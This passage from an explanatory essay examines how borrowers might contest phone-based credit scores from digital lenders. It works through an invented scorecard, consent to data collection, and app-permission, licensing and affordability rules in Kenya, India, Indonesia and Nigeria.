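3. Wrong inference: the records are accurate and the applicant's own, but the usual pattern does not hold for this applicant.
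4. Irrelevant signal: the feature should not count for anybody.
5. Discrimination: the scoring rule puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage.
6. Faulty model: the lender made a mistake in building or running it.

A challenge is easiest to win when the data is wrong. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has an outdated figure for her debts. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it concerned that figure, so the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right. If correcting the record reverses the decision, the lender has no good reason to resist, since resisting would mean doubting its own model. Suppose the seller takes some payments on a second SIM card and the lender missed ten days with more than KES 500. Adding them brings the score to exactly 600, and the seller gets the loan. The seller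 couldn't challenge the battery level this way because they can't check it.

A wrong-person claim can succeed even when every record is accurate. Someone with a recycled number can point to the date they registered the SIM card. The claim is harder to make for a shared phone. If the seller's sister took five of the 15 calls from unknown numbers, counting only the seller's own calls would give a score of 575, which is still a refusal. Proving that the sister took those calls would depend on her word, and admitting that several people use the phone could count against the seller with a lender that treats sharing as a sign of fraud, as the Nairobi startup Moonshot sometimes does.

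That leaves the claim that the lender drew the wrong inference from accurate data about the right person. Freiesleben and colleagues call the evidence for it "overruling evidence", meaning facts outside the model's features that would reverse the decision if the lender took them into account. How strong must it be? Suppose 40 points on the invented scorecard double the odds of repayment, and people who score 600 repay at odds of 8 to 1, or 89% of the time. At 560 the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The seller therefore needs evidence that doubles the odds. Three years of rent receipts for the stall would do it if, among applicants who score about 560, 60% of those who repay could produce such receipts and only 30% of those who default:

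odds with the receipts = 4 × (60% ÷ 30%) = 8

The seller would then be as good a risk as people the lender accepts. This kind of argument is attractive because it holds the lender to its own policy of lending to people who are likely enough to repay. But the lender has never asked for rent receipts, so nobody knows whether the 60% and 30% are accurate. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, the applicant has to explain why the new evidence should change the estimate, and in practice the two sides negotiate.

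The seller's point about the callers is weaker evidence than it first appears. Huang and Grote describe an imaginary vegan, Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue because vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he can show that the causal explanation behind the prediction doesn't hold for him. The seller has no such explanation to rebut because the lender claims only a correlation, as it does with the battery.

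Finding out whether the pattern holds among traders would settle the matter. A reviewer could pick out past borrowers who received many small payments from many people and check whether those with more unknown callers defaulted more often. Only the lender can run this comparison. If they did default more often, the seller's explanation of the calls, though true, is not a reason to remove the deduction. Otherwise, the lender should not make it.

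### Grounds about everybody else

Even when the data are accurate, the seller can also argue that they are irrelevant, that the score is discriminatory or that the model is faulty, but would need other people's records to prove any of these claims.

A borrower who calls a feature irrelevant may mean that it adds nothing to the prediction, or that a lender should ignore it even if it predicts. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, by Wachter and Mittelstadt, proposes a new right that would help people argue either point. It contends that European data protection law lets people check and correct the data used to assess them but gives them little say over what a firm concludes from those data. The new right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and hard-to-verify inferences used for important decisions, such as a forecast that somebody will not repay a loan. Before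 using such inferences at scale, a firm would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for them, that the inferences are relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge the inference itself.

A lender that uses battery level would already have trouble showing reliability, because none of the phone and website studies discussed earlier measured battery level. Acceptability involves weighing the intrusion against the benefit, and the calls feature looks worse than battery level on this test because counting unknown callers means reading both the call log and the contact list.

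Relevance is harder to define. If any solid correlation makes a feature relevant, the requirement adds nothing to reliability, and battery level passes once the lender has statistics linking it to default. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite as a precedent a former German provision on credit scoring, which required scientifically sound methods and relevant data and barred predictions based on a home address alone. A lender with good statistics on phone batteries could probably have satisfied it. If relevance instead requires a link that the applicant could recognize, battery level fails however well it predicts default. At a minimum, Wachter and Mittelstadt want firms to disclose counterintuitive links, such as "basing creditworthiness on clicking behavior", so that a discussion can start. A middle course would require some evidence of why a signal correlates with default, without banning odd signals.

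The larger benefit of the proposal is that it moves the burden of proof to the lender. The seller would need thousands of repayment records to show that battery level adds nothing, and the lender already has them.

Huang and Grote discuss discrimination through the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Besides knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview, he had to connect the result to his condition and show, with the help of earlier job reports, that the condition did not affect his work. A woman who sells vegetables would need similar evidence to contest her score as discriminatory. Sex is not a feature in the scorecard, so changing "woman" to "man" would leave the score at 560. Any disadvantage would come through features such as battery level, if women share phones or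 lack sockets more often than men do.

Approval rates could show whether a score disadvantages one group, but if a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, an investigator would need data on about 400 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of telling the gap from luck. One trader, or even ten comparing their notices, would have too few cases.

An explanation can contain signs that a model is faulty, but they are weak evidence that the applicant's own score is wrong. In the variant scorecard, where the deduction for unknown calls depends on the battery, raising the battery from 49% to 50% would add 31 points to the seller's score, which looks like a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when such a suspicion is correct, it shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or people with similar data. The lender may be scoring people just above 50% too generously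 and the seller about right.

They prefer a test that uses many models. A lender's choice among equally accurate models often comes down to accidents, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose it trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 70 refuse the seller while 30 approve. If approval is what the seller's features really warrant, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is, 30 are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting this applicant wrong:

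chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a good reason for a second look, but the 30% measures how much the decision about this person depends on the choice of model. It is not the probability that the refusal was a mistake, and most of the models did refuse. The applicant would have a much stronger argument if 70 models had approved and the lender were using one of the 30 that refused. Applicants can't train the models themselves to find the split, so Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report it.

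### The seller's appeal

Suppose the seller gets a review and brings a list of customers, and the reviewer accepts that these customers made all the calls from unknown numbers. The records are correct, since the seller did get 15 such calls a week. The reviewer has to decide what to do with an accurate figure that may mean nothing in this case, and the natural answer is to treat the seller as average on that feature.

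| What the reviewer does | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as it is | 560 | Refused |
| Sets calls with unknown numbers to the average of 8 | 581 | Refused |
| Sets battery level to the average of 65% | 580 | Refused |
| Sets both to the average | 601 | Approved |
| Cancels the deduction for unknown numbers altogether | 605 | Approved |

The seller was right about the calls but is still 19 points short of the cut-off. Canceling the deduction would raise the seller's score to 605, but it would also give the seller an advantage over the average applicant, who loses 24 points for unknown callers. If the lender canceled the deduction for everyone, typical scores would rise by about 24 points, and the lender would have to raise the cut-off to about 624 to keep lending to roughly the same number of people. The seller would again be 19 points short.

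To win, the seller must also persuade the reviewer to disregard the battery level, because a stall without a socket explains the low reading. A reviewer who may only correct records can't accept that argument, because the 45% is correct. The seller needs a reviewer with the authority to set a feature aside for this applicant. If the same problem keeps coming up, the reviewer also needs the authority to have the lender change the feature for everyone, so that the next trader from the same market doesn't have to win the same argument again.

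Wachter and Mittelstadt give a reason why the law seldom confers this authority. They compare a scoring model to the metric system, arguing that a patient can correct a doctor's record of her height but gains no right over the system used to measure it. The comparison is partly fair, since one applicant should not be able to rewrite a model that applies to thousands. But the metric system was not designed to sort patients, whereas the lender chose the three points per call to score applicants. The lender may also refit those points next month, and can set them aside for one person without changing anyone else's score.

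Letting the seller test changes on the model might help. Huang and Grote suggest allowing people a limited number of queries, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar "what-if" access. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes up to 50 test queries after an adverse decision. The applicant would choose what to change, so the lender could not offer only the explanations that suit it. With two queries, the seller would learn that proving the point about the callers is not enough, and could prepare an argument about the battery before spending an afternoon on the appeal. Lenders would object that four well-chosen queries reveal every weight in such a simple scorecard. Many applicants would also not know which queries to run, and Huang and Grote think they would need help from case workers.

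### Appeals in practice

App lenders mostly tell rejected applicants to try again later. InstaMoney's *My previous application was rejected. Can I reapply again?* advises borrowers in India to look up the reason for the rejection, correct any discrepancies and reapply after 30 days. The Nigerian lender Carbon accepts at most four applications from each applicant every 15 days. Lenders outside emerging markets also tell people to reapply. Zopa's *Why was my loan application declined?* tells customers of the British digital lender that it can't give the exact reason "for security reasons", lists some common ones, and invites them to reapply after 45 days.

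Lenders also offer customer service, and Tala's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a free phone line, email, chat and a text number as ways for Kenyan customers to discuss repayment. Branch offers its Indian customers in-app chat and email and promises to call within 48 hours about more complex issues, which would be soon enough to matter for a one-month loan. But a call becomes a review only if the lender's employee has some standard for judging a score and the power to change it. Stewart lists the lack of either among five ways a contest can fail. The person may get no reason, a reason but no evidence with which to test it, evidence but nobody to hear the challenge, a hearing without standards, or a successful challenge that changes nothing.

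Going to a regulator takes longer. In the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Peter Macharia Waithira versus LOLC Kenya Microfinance Bank Limited* (2026), a former employee objected to notices about him that the bank had posted on social media. He complained on January 15, 2026, and the Office wrote to the bank on March 16. The bank never replied, and on April 14 the Office ordered it to erase his images within 14 days and recommended that prosecutors charge its directors with obstruction. The case did not involve scoring, but it gives an idea of the pace, since even an uncontested complaint took 89 days, longer than many app loans last. An order to erase images also would not help somebody who wants a lender to reconsider a score.

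Published cases in which a borrower got a digital lender to change a phone-based score are hard to find. The woman who challenged Dun & Bradstreet in Austria came close, but she won only a right to an explanation, and the European court did not decide whether she was creditworthy. The Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest concerned its models, but the state brought that case, not a refused borrower. Customer service staff may well reverse some refusals that never become public.

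The wider record on algorithmic decisions suggests, with a large caveat, that evidence matters more than explanation. Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, covering employment, housing, credit, policing and other fields. In the cases that had ended, people who obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Four of the unsuccessful cases involved detailed explanations but no such evidence. As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that access to evidence causes success, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and strong cases are more likely to win access. A settlement also had to reach $50,000 to count as a success. A KES 5,000 loan is worth about $40, so disputes like the seller's would rarely get into such a collection.

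Even a proper human review might not improve decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* says that people can respond to new arguments in ways a mechanical process cannot, but warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The warning applies most clearly to a reviewer who looks at the same four numbers and overrides the score on a hunch. The seller's reviewer, however, would have a customer list that the model didn't use. A lender could limit appeals to new evidence like this and track whether the people who win them repay as often as those who score just over 600. The lender would also learn how often some people below the cut-off repay.

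People who face such decisions seem to want support as well as a hearing. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them about a system Amsterdam had planned for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The participants wanted to discuss the decision with officials, to get support from the city and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible. The case was hypothetical, and the participants were homeowners or tenants with a place to let. Borrowers with less money and time probably need more help, and the Center for Financial Inclusion notes that low-income consumers already struggle to use existing grievance channels.

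### Whether a small loan is worth an appeal

The economic objection is that careful reviews cost too much for small loans. If a loan of KES 5,000 brings in a fee of KES 500, and a review takes an hour of staff time at KES 400, the review uses up most of the fee before the lender has allowed for any defaults. The seller also loses an afternoon's trade.

But the lender pays only when somebody appeals. If 2% of refused applicants do, the cost is KES 8 per refusal, while an approved seller who borrows every month brings in KES 6,000 a year. Since a stall without a socket stays that way, an uncorrected mistake can keep the seller from getting any loan that depends on the same rule. The objection is stronger against an hour-long review for everyone than against appeals, and a corrected record needs almost no human review.

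The case against individual review is strongest for complaints about irrelevance, discrimination and faulty models, which an hour with one applicant would not settle. The lender or a regulator can assess these better by testing the rule across many people. Huang and Grote similarly argue that experts should have to show that a model is reliable and fair, while individuals contest its decisions about them.

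In one such test, the lender makes some loans that its rule would refuse. It could choose from applicants who score 560 with a battery level that averages 25%, but who would score 600 at the average level of 65%. If the model is right about batteries, about 20% of them will default. If battery level doesn't predict default, about 11% will, like other people at 600. The lender could pick 500 of these applicants at random, enough to tell 20% from 11%, and lend each KES 5,000. Even at the higher default rate, it would lose about KES 500,000 and earn KES 200,000 in fees, a net cost of KES 300,000. Spread over 300,000 applications, that is one shilling each.

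Audits can also look for discrimination, though outsiders have known little about how lenders do this. *Across the Field*, from the American research and advocacy group Upturn, describes a 2026 paper as one of the first empirical accounts of how financial institutions test for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It also reports that fair lending law has shaped their practices, so lenders in countries without such law may not run these tests unprompted.

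An audit can help individual applicants if the lender acts on it. A lender that finds its battery feature worthless can rescore everybody it refused in the past six months and text those who now pass. Treating everyone as average on battery level would put the seller at 580, which is still too low, but people with fewer unknown callers would hear from the lender without having to complain. Stewart's objection that an applicant can't use a finding of "3% disparate impact" to challenge a personal refusal applies to audits that end in a report.

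Collective complaints can prompt an audit that a lender would rather not do. A market association with several hundred members could gather their approval figures and serve Nigeria's public-interest grievance notice. It would need to show enough of a pattern that the lender or the regulator has to test the battery rule, but it would not need to prove the rule wrong.

Individual appeals are still needed for the other grounds, because an audit of 300,000 applications will not reveal that the seller's sister answers the phone on Thursdays, or that the previous owner of a number left an unpaid debt.

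## Consent to data collection and the limits regulators set instead

A lender facing an appeal about battery levels or phone calls can reply that the applicant agreed to let the app collect those data. This reply carries some weight under Kenyan law, where consent is one of the exceptions that let a lender decide by computer alone. The strength of the reply depends on what the applicant agreed to and under what conditions.

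### What valid consent requires

The *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2024), from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), states that consent must be "express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed" and given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Tapping a button is an affirmative action, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The person must be told what the lender will collect and why, understand it, be free to refuse, and agree to a specific purpose. Kenya's Data Protection Act also lets people withdraw their consent at any time.

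Suppose the vegetable seller needs KES 5,000 to buy stock at five in the morning and installs the lender's app at nine the evening before. The phone shows separate requests to let the app read the contact list, the call log and text messages, each with buttons to allow or refuse.

These boxes name a kind of record, but not the feature that the lender computes from it and scores. Someone who lets the app read the call log and the contacts does not learn that the lender will compare the two and deduct three points for each call with a number not in the contacts. Battery level has no box, because any Android app can read it without asking. The seller could learn about it only from the privacy policy, if at all.

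Even after reading the consent request, the seller cannot judge whether sharing the call log is wise without some idea of whether it will help or hurt the application. Nobody can work that out by thinking about their own calls, though people can at least make a sensible guess about how their mobile-money records will affect the decision.

Whether the seller is free to refuse depends partly on how the lender built the app. Android lets people refuse one permission and grant the others, but the lender can program the app to stop unless it gets all of them. Under Kenya's Act, one factor in judging whether consent was free is whether the lender made the service conditional on data it did not need for the contract. A lender can lend without knowing the state of the applicant's battery, so a lender whose app requires such data would have difficulty showing that consent was free.

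The purpose is seldom specific either. Once the app can read the inbox, the lender could use the same messages to score the seller, plan its advertising or develop another product, even though consent to a credit check does not cover advertising.

The seller can withdraw by switching the permission off, which stops the app from reading new messages. It doesn't delete the copies on the lender's servers, and under the Act it doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful. Nor can the lender easily remove one person's influence from a model it has already trained. (Complete deletion would also hurt a seller who wanted to appeal, because the lender would have destroyed the evidence.)

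A lender whose consent screen fails these tests may still be acting legally, because the Act allows several other grounds for using personal data, including necessity for a contract and the lender's legitimate interests. But a lender that relies on those grounds has to argue that it needs the data, and it can no longer answer complaints by pointing to the borrower's consent.

### What borrowers read, know and accept

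*Time to Take Data Privacy Concerns Seriously in Digital Lending*, published by CGAP, a financial inclusion research and policy group housed at the World Bank, observed that users of Kenya's early loan apps skipped the terms and conditions because they were in a hurry or because the terms were long or complicated. In a later trial with the lender Jumo in Kenya, CGAP's researchers replaced an optional link to the terms with a screen that made borrowers choose whether to view them. The share who looked rose from about one in ten to about one in four. So design helps, but about three quarters of borrowers still agreed to terms they had not opened.

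People can look at terms without taking them in. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child, and some 98% failed to notice. The students had little at stake. Borrowers may be more careful, though probably about the price and the due date. Permission requests attract a little more attention. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that 17% of Android users paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and that only 3% of survey respondents could answer three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android listed all permissions before installation. It now asks for the sensitive ones one at a time, so the share of users who notice them is probably higher, though the share who understand them may not be.

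Borrowers who pay little attention to data collection may still care about their privacy. Huan Tang varied how much personal information a Chinese online lender demanded, and more applicants finished the form when it asked for less. Tang estimated from their choices that the average borrower valued keeping a social media identity and an employer's contact details private at about 230 yuan, or 70% of an average day's pay. These applicants knew what they were disclosing because they had to type it in. When an app reads the data silently, applicants have no chance to object, so completion rates will not reflect any objections they would have had.

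The Indian borrower who thought the apps relied only on what people typed never had that occasion. In the law master's thesis *Regulating Consumer Data Protection in Kenya's Digital Credit Services*, Oundo (2025) concludes that informed consent is inadequate in Kenyan digital lending because people agree without understanding the implications. Oundo blames complex terms, low digital literacy and manipulative design, and recommends "dynamic consent", which would let borrowers change what they share over time. This would make consent easier to withdraw and its purposes more specific, but people who don't read one consent screen would have to manage several.

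### Inferences and other people's data

Even a borrower who reads the terms carefully can consent only to uses the lender knows about at the time. Suppose the seller agrees to let the lender read mobile-money texts to check income. The lender might infer from the same texts that the seller gambles, has separated from a spouse or is paying for treatment at a clinic. The seller had no chance to consider these inferences when agreeing to share the messages. The lender may not have thought of them either, since data teams look for patterns after they have the data.

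The conclusions also depend on other people. An average battery level of 45% matters to the lender only because other borrowers with low batteries defaulted. The seller's refusal would not undo what the lender learned from them, and it can itself become a signal. Suppose the lender makes the battery reading optional and scores anyone who withholds it as if they had the average applicant's reading, 65%. People with readings above 65% will share them and people below will not. The lender soon notices that those who withhold have low batteries and scores them as if their reading were lower, say 45%. Now everybody between 45% and 65% does better to share, the average among the rest falls again, and in the end almost nobody gains from keeping the reading private. To make the choice free, a rule would have to stop the lender from lowering people's scores for withholding the reading. The reading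 could then raise scores but hardly ever lower them, so the lender might as well stop using it.

Contact lists raise a different problem, because they hold the names and numbers of people who never saw the consent screen. If 10,000 borrowers have 200 contacts each, the lender receives two million entries, many of them about the same people. An entry can also reveal something about the contact. If the seller saved a number as "Mary TB clinic", the lender may learn about Mary's health, and the seller can't consent on her behalf. Kenya's Act generally requires a firm to collect personal data from the person concerned, and it is hard to see which exception would cover a whole phone book.

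Lenders could avoid most of this if the app compared the call log with the contact list locally and sent them only the number 15. Mary's details would never leave the seller's phone. The seller would still lose 45 points for the calls, so the objection that the signal is irrelevant would remain, but the objection on behalf of third parties would largely disappear. A lender that insists on uploading the full list probably wants it for something other than the score, and in this market the obvious other use has been debt collection.

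Draft regulations from the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) for lenders that do not take deposits cover people whom the borrower deliberately names. A guarantor would have to consent before being appointed. A borrower who lists someone as a contact person would have to tell them that the lender already has their details, but would not need their consent. Neither clause does much for the other people in the borrower's phone contacts.

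### Whether choosing the loan is consenting

Defenders of phone-based lending can concede that nobody reads the terms and still argue that borrowers have consented in the sense that matters:

1. Adults are entitled to trade information about themselves for a loan.
2. Applicants know that the app looks at their phone, even if they don't know the details.
3. They could decline, and they go ahead.
4. So they have consented, and the lender does them no wrong by using the data.

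This argument has considerable merit. People take medicines without understanding the chemistry, and few would say they haven't consented. Many of the Indian borrowers were grateful for the apps. Someone on their tenth loan has a fair idea of what they give up in exchange, and it would be condescending to tell them that their choice doesn't count.

But the medicine comparison works because somebody qualified has checked that the ingredients belong there. The second premise is true of the general fact that the app looks at the phone, but not of the particulars that would surprise people. A borrower can sensibly accept "we check your phone records" on the assumption that the lender looks for things connected with money. That general consent covers a mobile-money history but not a battery reading, just as agreeing to a medical examination doesn't cover whatever the doctor happens to be curious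 about.

The third premise raises the objection that people who need money today cannot really refuse. Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food* reported in 2026 that more people were taking digital loans to pay for food and fees. But need alone does not invalidate consent. A patient with appendicitis can consent to surgery despite having no attractive alternative, and if need invalidated consent, poor people could never validly agree to borrow. The objection becomes strong when the lender uses the need to obtain something the loan does not require. A surgeon who operated only on patients who handed over their address books would be exploiting them, even if they signed willingly. Kenya has 281 licensed lenders, so an applicant can in principle go elsewhere, but this helps only if some of the others ask for less and the applicant can find out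 which ones in time.

Refused applicants give up the same data as borrowers but get only the chance of a loan. A chance can be worth paying for, as with an application fee. But Kenya's draft regulations would ban lenders from charging applicants registration or membership fees, presumably because a lender could profit from people it never meant to serve. Data from refused applicants can be valuable to a lender in the same way, and the draft contains no equivalent ban.

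The strongest reply to all this is that a ban on data may take away the only offer an applicant has. A simplified example shows when that happens. A lender charges KES 500 on a loan of KES 5,000, and a borrower who defaults pays back nothing. The lender breaks even when the default rate d satisfies

500 × (1 − d) = 5,000 × d

which gives d = 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose that 1,000 thin-file applicants have an average default rate of 15%, and that phone data let the lender pick out 600 whose rate is 8%. It lends to those 600, earns KES 276,000 in fees, loses KES 240,000 and makes a small profit. If a regulator bans the data and the lender lends to all 1,000, it earns KES 425,000 and loses KES 750,000. It will stop lending, and the 552 good borrowers among the 600 lose their loans.

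The lender might instead raise its fee to about KES 880 to break even again. The 552 would each pay KES 380 more, and the 298 reliable people among the 400 the score used to reject could borrow. So a ban can move costs from one group of good borrowers to another instead of ending the market. But some safe customers would leave at the higher price, which would push the default rate and the fee up further.

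The example assumes that all the sorting comes from the banned data. If mobile-money records can pick out nearly the same 600 people, the ban hurts borrowers very little, so each type of data has to be considered separately. Collecting contact lists harms third parties and has obvious potential for abuse, and Kenya's experience suggests that lenders can manage without them. Google has barred loan apps in its store from reading contacts since 2023, and the outstanding loans of Kenya's licensed lenders still doubled in the year to June 2026. Part of that growth came from newly licensed firms, some of which don't use apps, but the market would not have grown like this if it depended on contact lists. A ban on using mobile-money data would be much harder to defend. It is unknown how much a ban on using battery level would hurt borrowers.

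### Limits on what apps may read

Google's rules have changed more apps than any regulator's. Its policy for personal loan apps, tightened in May 2023, bars them from reading contacts, photos, videos and the phone's precise location. A separate policy lets apps read texts and call logs only if Google accepts that their main function needs it, with exceptions for some uses of financial messages. Google removes apps from its store if they break these rules, a quicker sanction than most regulators have.

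India's Reserve Bank reached similar limits through law. Its 2025 directions on digital lending, which carried over rules from 2022, require lenders to keep their apps out of files and media, contact lists, call logs and telephony functions. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up the customer, with explicit consent. Lenders may collect other data only if they need it and have prior consent, recorded in an audit trail. Borrowers can refuse particular uses, revoke consent and have the app delete their data. They can therefore consent only to collection that the regulator already allows.

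Indonesia's Financial Services Authority allowed online lending platforms to access only the camera, microphone and location on phones. A short list of permitted items is easier to check than a long list of forbidden ones, and it does not need revising when phones gain new sensors.

Kenya sets a general standard instead of listing specific types of data. The Central Bank of Kenya's (2022) digital credit regulations allow a lender to collect only the customer information "reasonably required" for appraising, approving, paying out and collecting a loan. The 2025 draft repeated the phrase. A lender can argue that anything that improves its score is reasonably required for appraisal, which would leave the rule with no effect on scoring. Under a stricter reading, a lender could not collect data if it could appraise the loan about as well without them. Regulators have not settled the matter. Business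 Daily's 2025 article *Spam messaging, doxing* reported that the ODPC, the central bank and the communications regulator had said nothing about how to put data minimization into practice.

The table applies these rules to the four features of the invented scorecard.

| Feature | Google's store | India | Indonesia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average battery level | Not restricted | Unclear | No permission needed, so the limit may not bite | Depends on "reasonably required" |
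| Outgoing calls, from the phone's log | Only with Google's approval | Barred | Barred | Depends on "reasonably required" |
| Calls with numbers not in the contacts | Barred | Barred | Barred | Depends on "reasonably required" |
| Mobile-money days, from texts | Only with Google's approval | Need and consent | Barred | Probably allowed |

All three of the stricter systems would make the lender drop the unknown-callers feature, which hurt the seller most compared with the average applicant. Battery level has the least to do with credit, but it is the hardest feature for any of them to restrict, because their limits follow the phone's permission system. That system protects private content, and a battery reading reveals little that is private. Indonesia would block even the texts that record mobile-money payments, the most relevant data on the phone, but might allow battery readings.

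The limits apply to apps, which leaves lenders other ways to get data. A telephone company can give a lender call records and payment histories without collecting anything from the borrower's phone, so such rules favor lenders that partner with one. Some Nairobi startups collect data through software kits inside other firms' banking and finance apps, which may not count as loan apps.

To cover battery level, a rule would have to specify what information may go into a credit assessment, whatever its source. The European Union's new consumer credit directive comes close. It bars social networks as a source and requires the assessment to rest on necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A battery reading would hardly count as such information.

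### Licenses, app removals and fines

Licensing lets a regulator deal with a lender's conduct as a whole. License applicants in Kenya must submit their credit policy, data protection policies and a description of their computer systems, among other things. The 2022 regulations allow the central bank to suspend or revoke the license of a firm that breaks the rules. In a statement quoted by Capital FM, the bank said its reviews focused on "business models, consumer protection and fitness and propriety" of owners and managers. It did not mention scoring models, although the description of computer systems could in principle cover them.

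Much of the enforcement of licensing rules happens through app stores. Google began requiring Kenyan loan apps to prove they had a license or had applied for one, and in early 2023 it removed hundreds that had not done so. Its policy for Nigeria requires approval from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which began registering digital lenders in 2022 and has asked Google to take down unapproved apps. A removed app can return under another name or spread as a file that people install directly, and its customers then lose whatever protection Google's data limits gave them.

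In Nigeria's best-known early penalty, the government's technology agency fined Soko Lending ten million naira in August 2021 for messaging a borrower's phone contacts about the borrower's debt. The consumer commission's 2025 lending regulations raised the maximum penalty to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover.

Kenyan fines have been modest. In 2025 the High Court upheld a penalty of KES 2.6 million against the digital lender Ceres Tech after three people complained about unsolicited promotional messages and calls, according to Business Daily. Three months earlier the court had dismissed the lender Mulla Pride's challenge to a penalty of KES 2.9 million for similar conduct. At KES 500 in fees per loan, Ceres Tech's fine equals the fees on 5,200 loans, which is painful for a small firm but negligible for a large one. But the fine also comes to almost KES 870,000 per complainant, and a lender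 that annoyed thousands of people could not afford many such cases.

### Affordability checks and Kenya's new regulations

Kenya has also begun to regulate the lending decision itself. The 2022 regulations required lenders to take reasonable steps to assess whether a customer could repay before advancing credit. In March 2026 the central bank and two other regulators backed a stricter draft, the Financial Consumer Protection Framework. TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* reports that lenders would have to check income, expenses and existing debt, use "appropriately reliable information", and document that the customer can repay "without financial hardship". The article opens as if the rules already applied, but ends by describing what they would do if adopted.

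TechCabal concludes that the requirement would limit models that rely mainly on behavioral data. That seems right for lenders that use only that data. A score predicts whether someone will repay, and people can repay by skipping meals, so a high score does not show that the borrower can afford the loan. Battery level is not information about income, expenses or debt. But the reported text would not stop a lender from checking affordability and also refusing applicants because of a phone-based score.

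Affordability rules restrict lending but give nobody a right to a loan, so the vegetable seller could easily afford KES 5,000, pass the check and still fall 40 points short. The check would help her indirectly, since the lender would have to gather evidence of income that she could cite in an appeal. It could also harm her if lenders insisted on payslips, which market traders don't have. Much depends on whether a mobile-money history counts as reliable evidence of income.

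The case for such checks rests partly on the central bank's default figures, which TechCabal gives as more than 80% for loans below KES 1,000 and about 69% for loans between KES 1,000 and KES 5,000. The figures probably describe loans on the books at one moment, where unpaid loans accumulate as repaid ones drop off. They can't be shares of all loans made, because if 69% of borrowers paid nothing back, a lender would have to charge the rest more than twice the loan amount in interest and fees to break even. The figures still suggest that collecting extensive phone data has not prevented widespread defaults on very small loans.

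The regulations for lenders themselves have changed too. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), from May, explained that new regulations for "non-deposit taking credit providers" would cover both digital and non-digital lenders and would revoke the 2022 regulations once published. On October 3, 2026, Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* described them as freshly published, so they have probably replaced the 2022 ones. They differ from the 2025 draft in at least two ways. They add a fine of KES 1 million for late payment of annual fees, and Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans* (2026) reported that repayments would go first to the principal, whereas the draft put interest first. The draft is therefore only an indication of what the law now requires.

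| Kenyan rule | Status | Bearing on scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Digital credit regulations, 2022 | In force from April 22, 2022; revoked once the new regulations are published | An ability-to-repay check; data must be "reasonably required" |
| Regulations for non-deposit-taking lenders | Draft in August 2025; published by October 3, 2026, with changes | In the draft, reasons for every refusal, and no outsourcing of the decision to lend |
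| Financial Consumer Protection Framework | Draft, March 2026 | Affordability evidence; no reported ban on behavioral scores |

The draft regulations' clauses on credit policy, credit appraisal and computer systems do not mention artificial intelligence or automated decisions, although Amadala (2026), in *Kenyan digital lenders tighten customer verification as CBK rules bite*, wrote that the new regulations should bring more rigorous oversight of lending driven by both. A lender would have to tell the central bank when it changed its IT system and get approval before changing a loan product or its pricing, but these requirements do not obviously cover refitting a scoring model.

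Some general clauses in the draft could still affect scores. It would require a lender to give reasons for refusing an application even if the applicant does not ask, which would go beyond Kenya's data protection rules. It would prohibit discrimination on grounds such as sex, tribe and health. It would also forbid lenders to outsource the decision to grant loans. A lender that buys a score from another company and follows it nearly every time has arguably outsourced the decision, on reasoning similar to the European court's about the German credit bureau.

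The draft also partly fixed a gap in the 2022 regulations, which define a customer as a person who obtains credit. Read literally, the duties to resolve customers' complaints and limit the collection of customers' data do not protect people the lender refuses. Read sensibly, the limit on data must include applicants, because it refers to credit appraisal, which happens before anyone has a loan. The draft added a wider term, "consumer", that includes people seeking credit, and used it in the ban on discrimination, but kept "customer" in the clauses on complaints and data collection.

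Banks are under a separate regime. The central bank has warned them that they must seek approval before using AI to approve or reject loans (Ngugi, *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*). The requirement could cover very large phone-based products such as those of KCB and NCBA, which are banks. If it did not also apply to app lenders, it would leave a gap, since their customers often have the thinnest credit files.

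### What the complaints are about

Complaints about digital lenders have made up much of the ODPC's caseload from the start. By September 30, 2022, about seven months after its complaints procedure took effect, the Office had received 1,030 complaints and admitted 555, of which 299, or 54%, concerned digital lenders. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's Data Commission clamps down on digital lenders* reported these figures along with the Office's plan to audit 40 lenders. In 2024 digital finance firms accounted for a third of the Office's determinations, from more than 5,000 complaints, according to Business Daily. The two shares can't be compared directly because the first is of admitted complaints and the second is of determinations.

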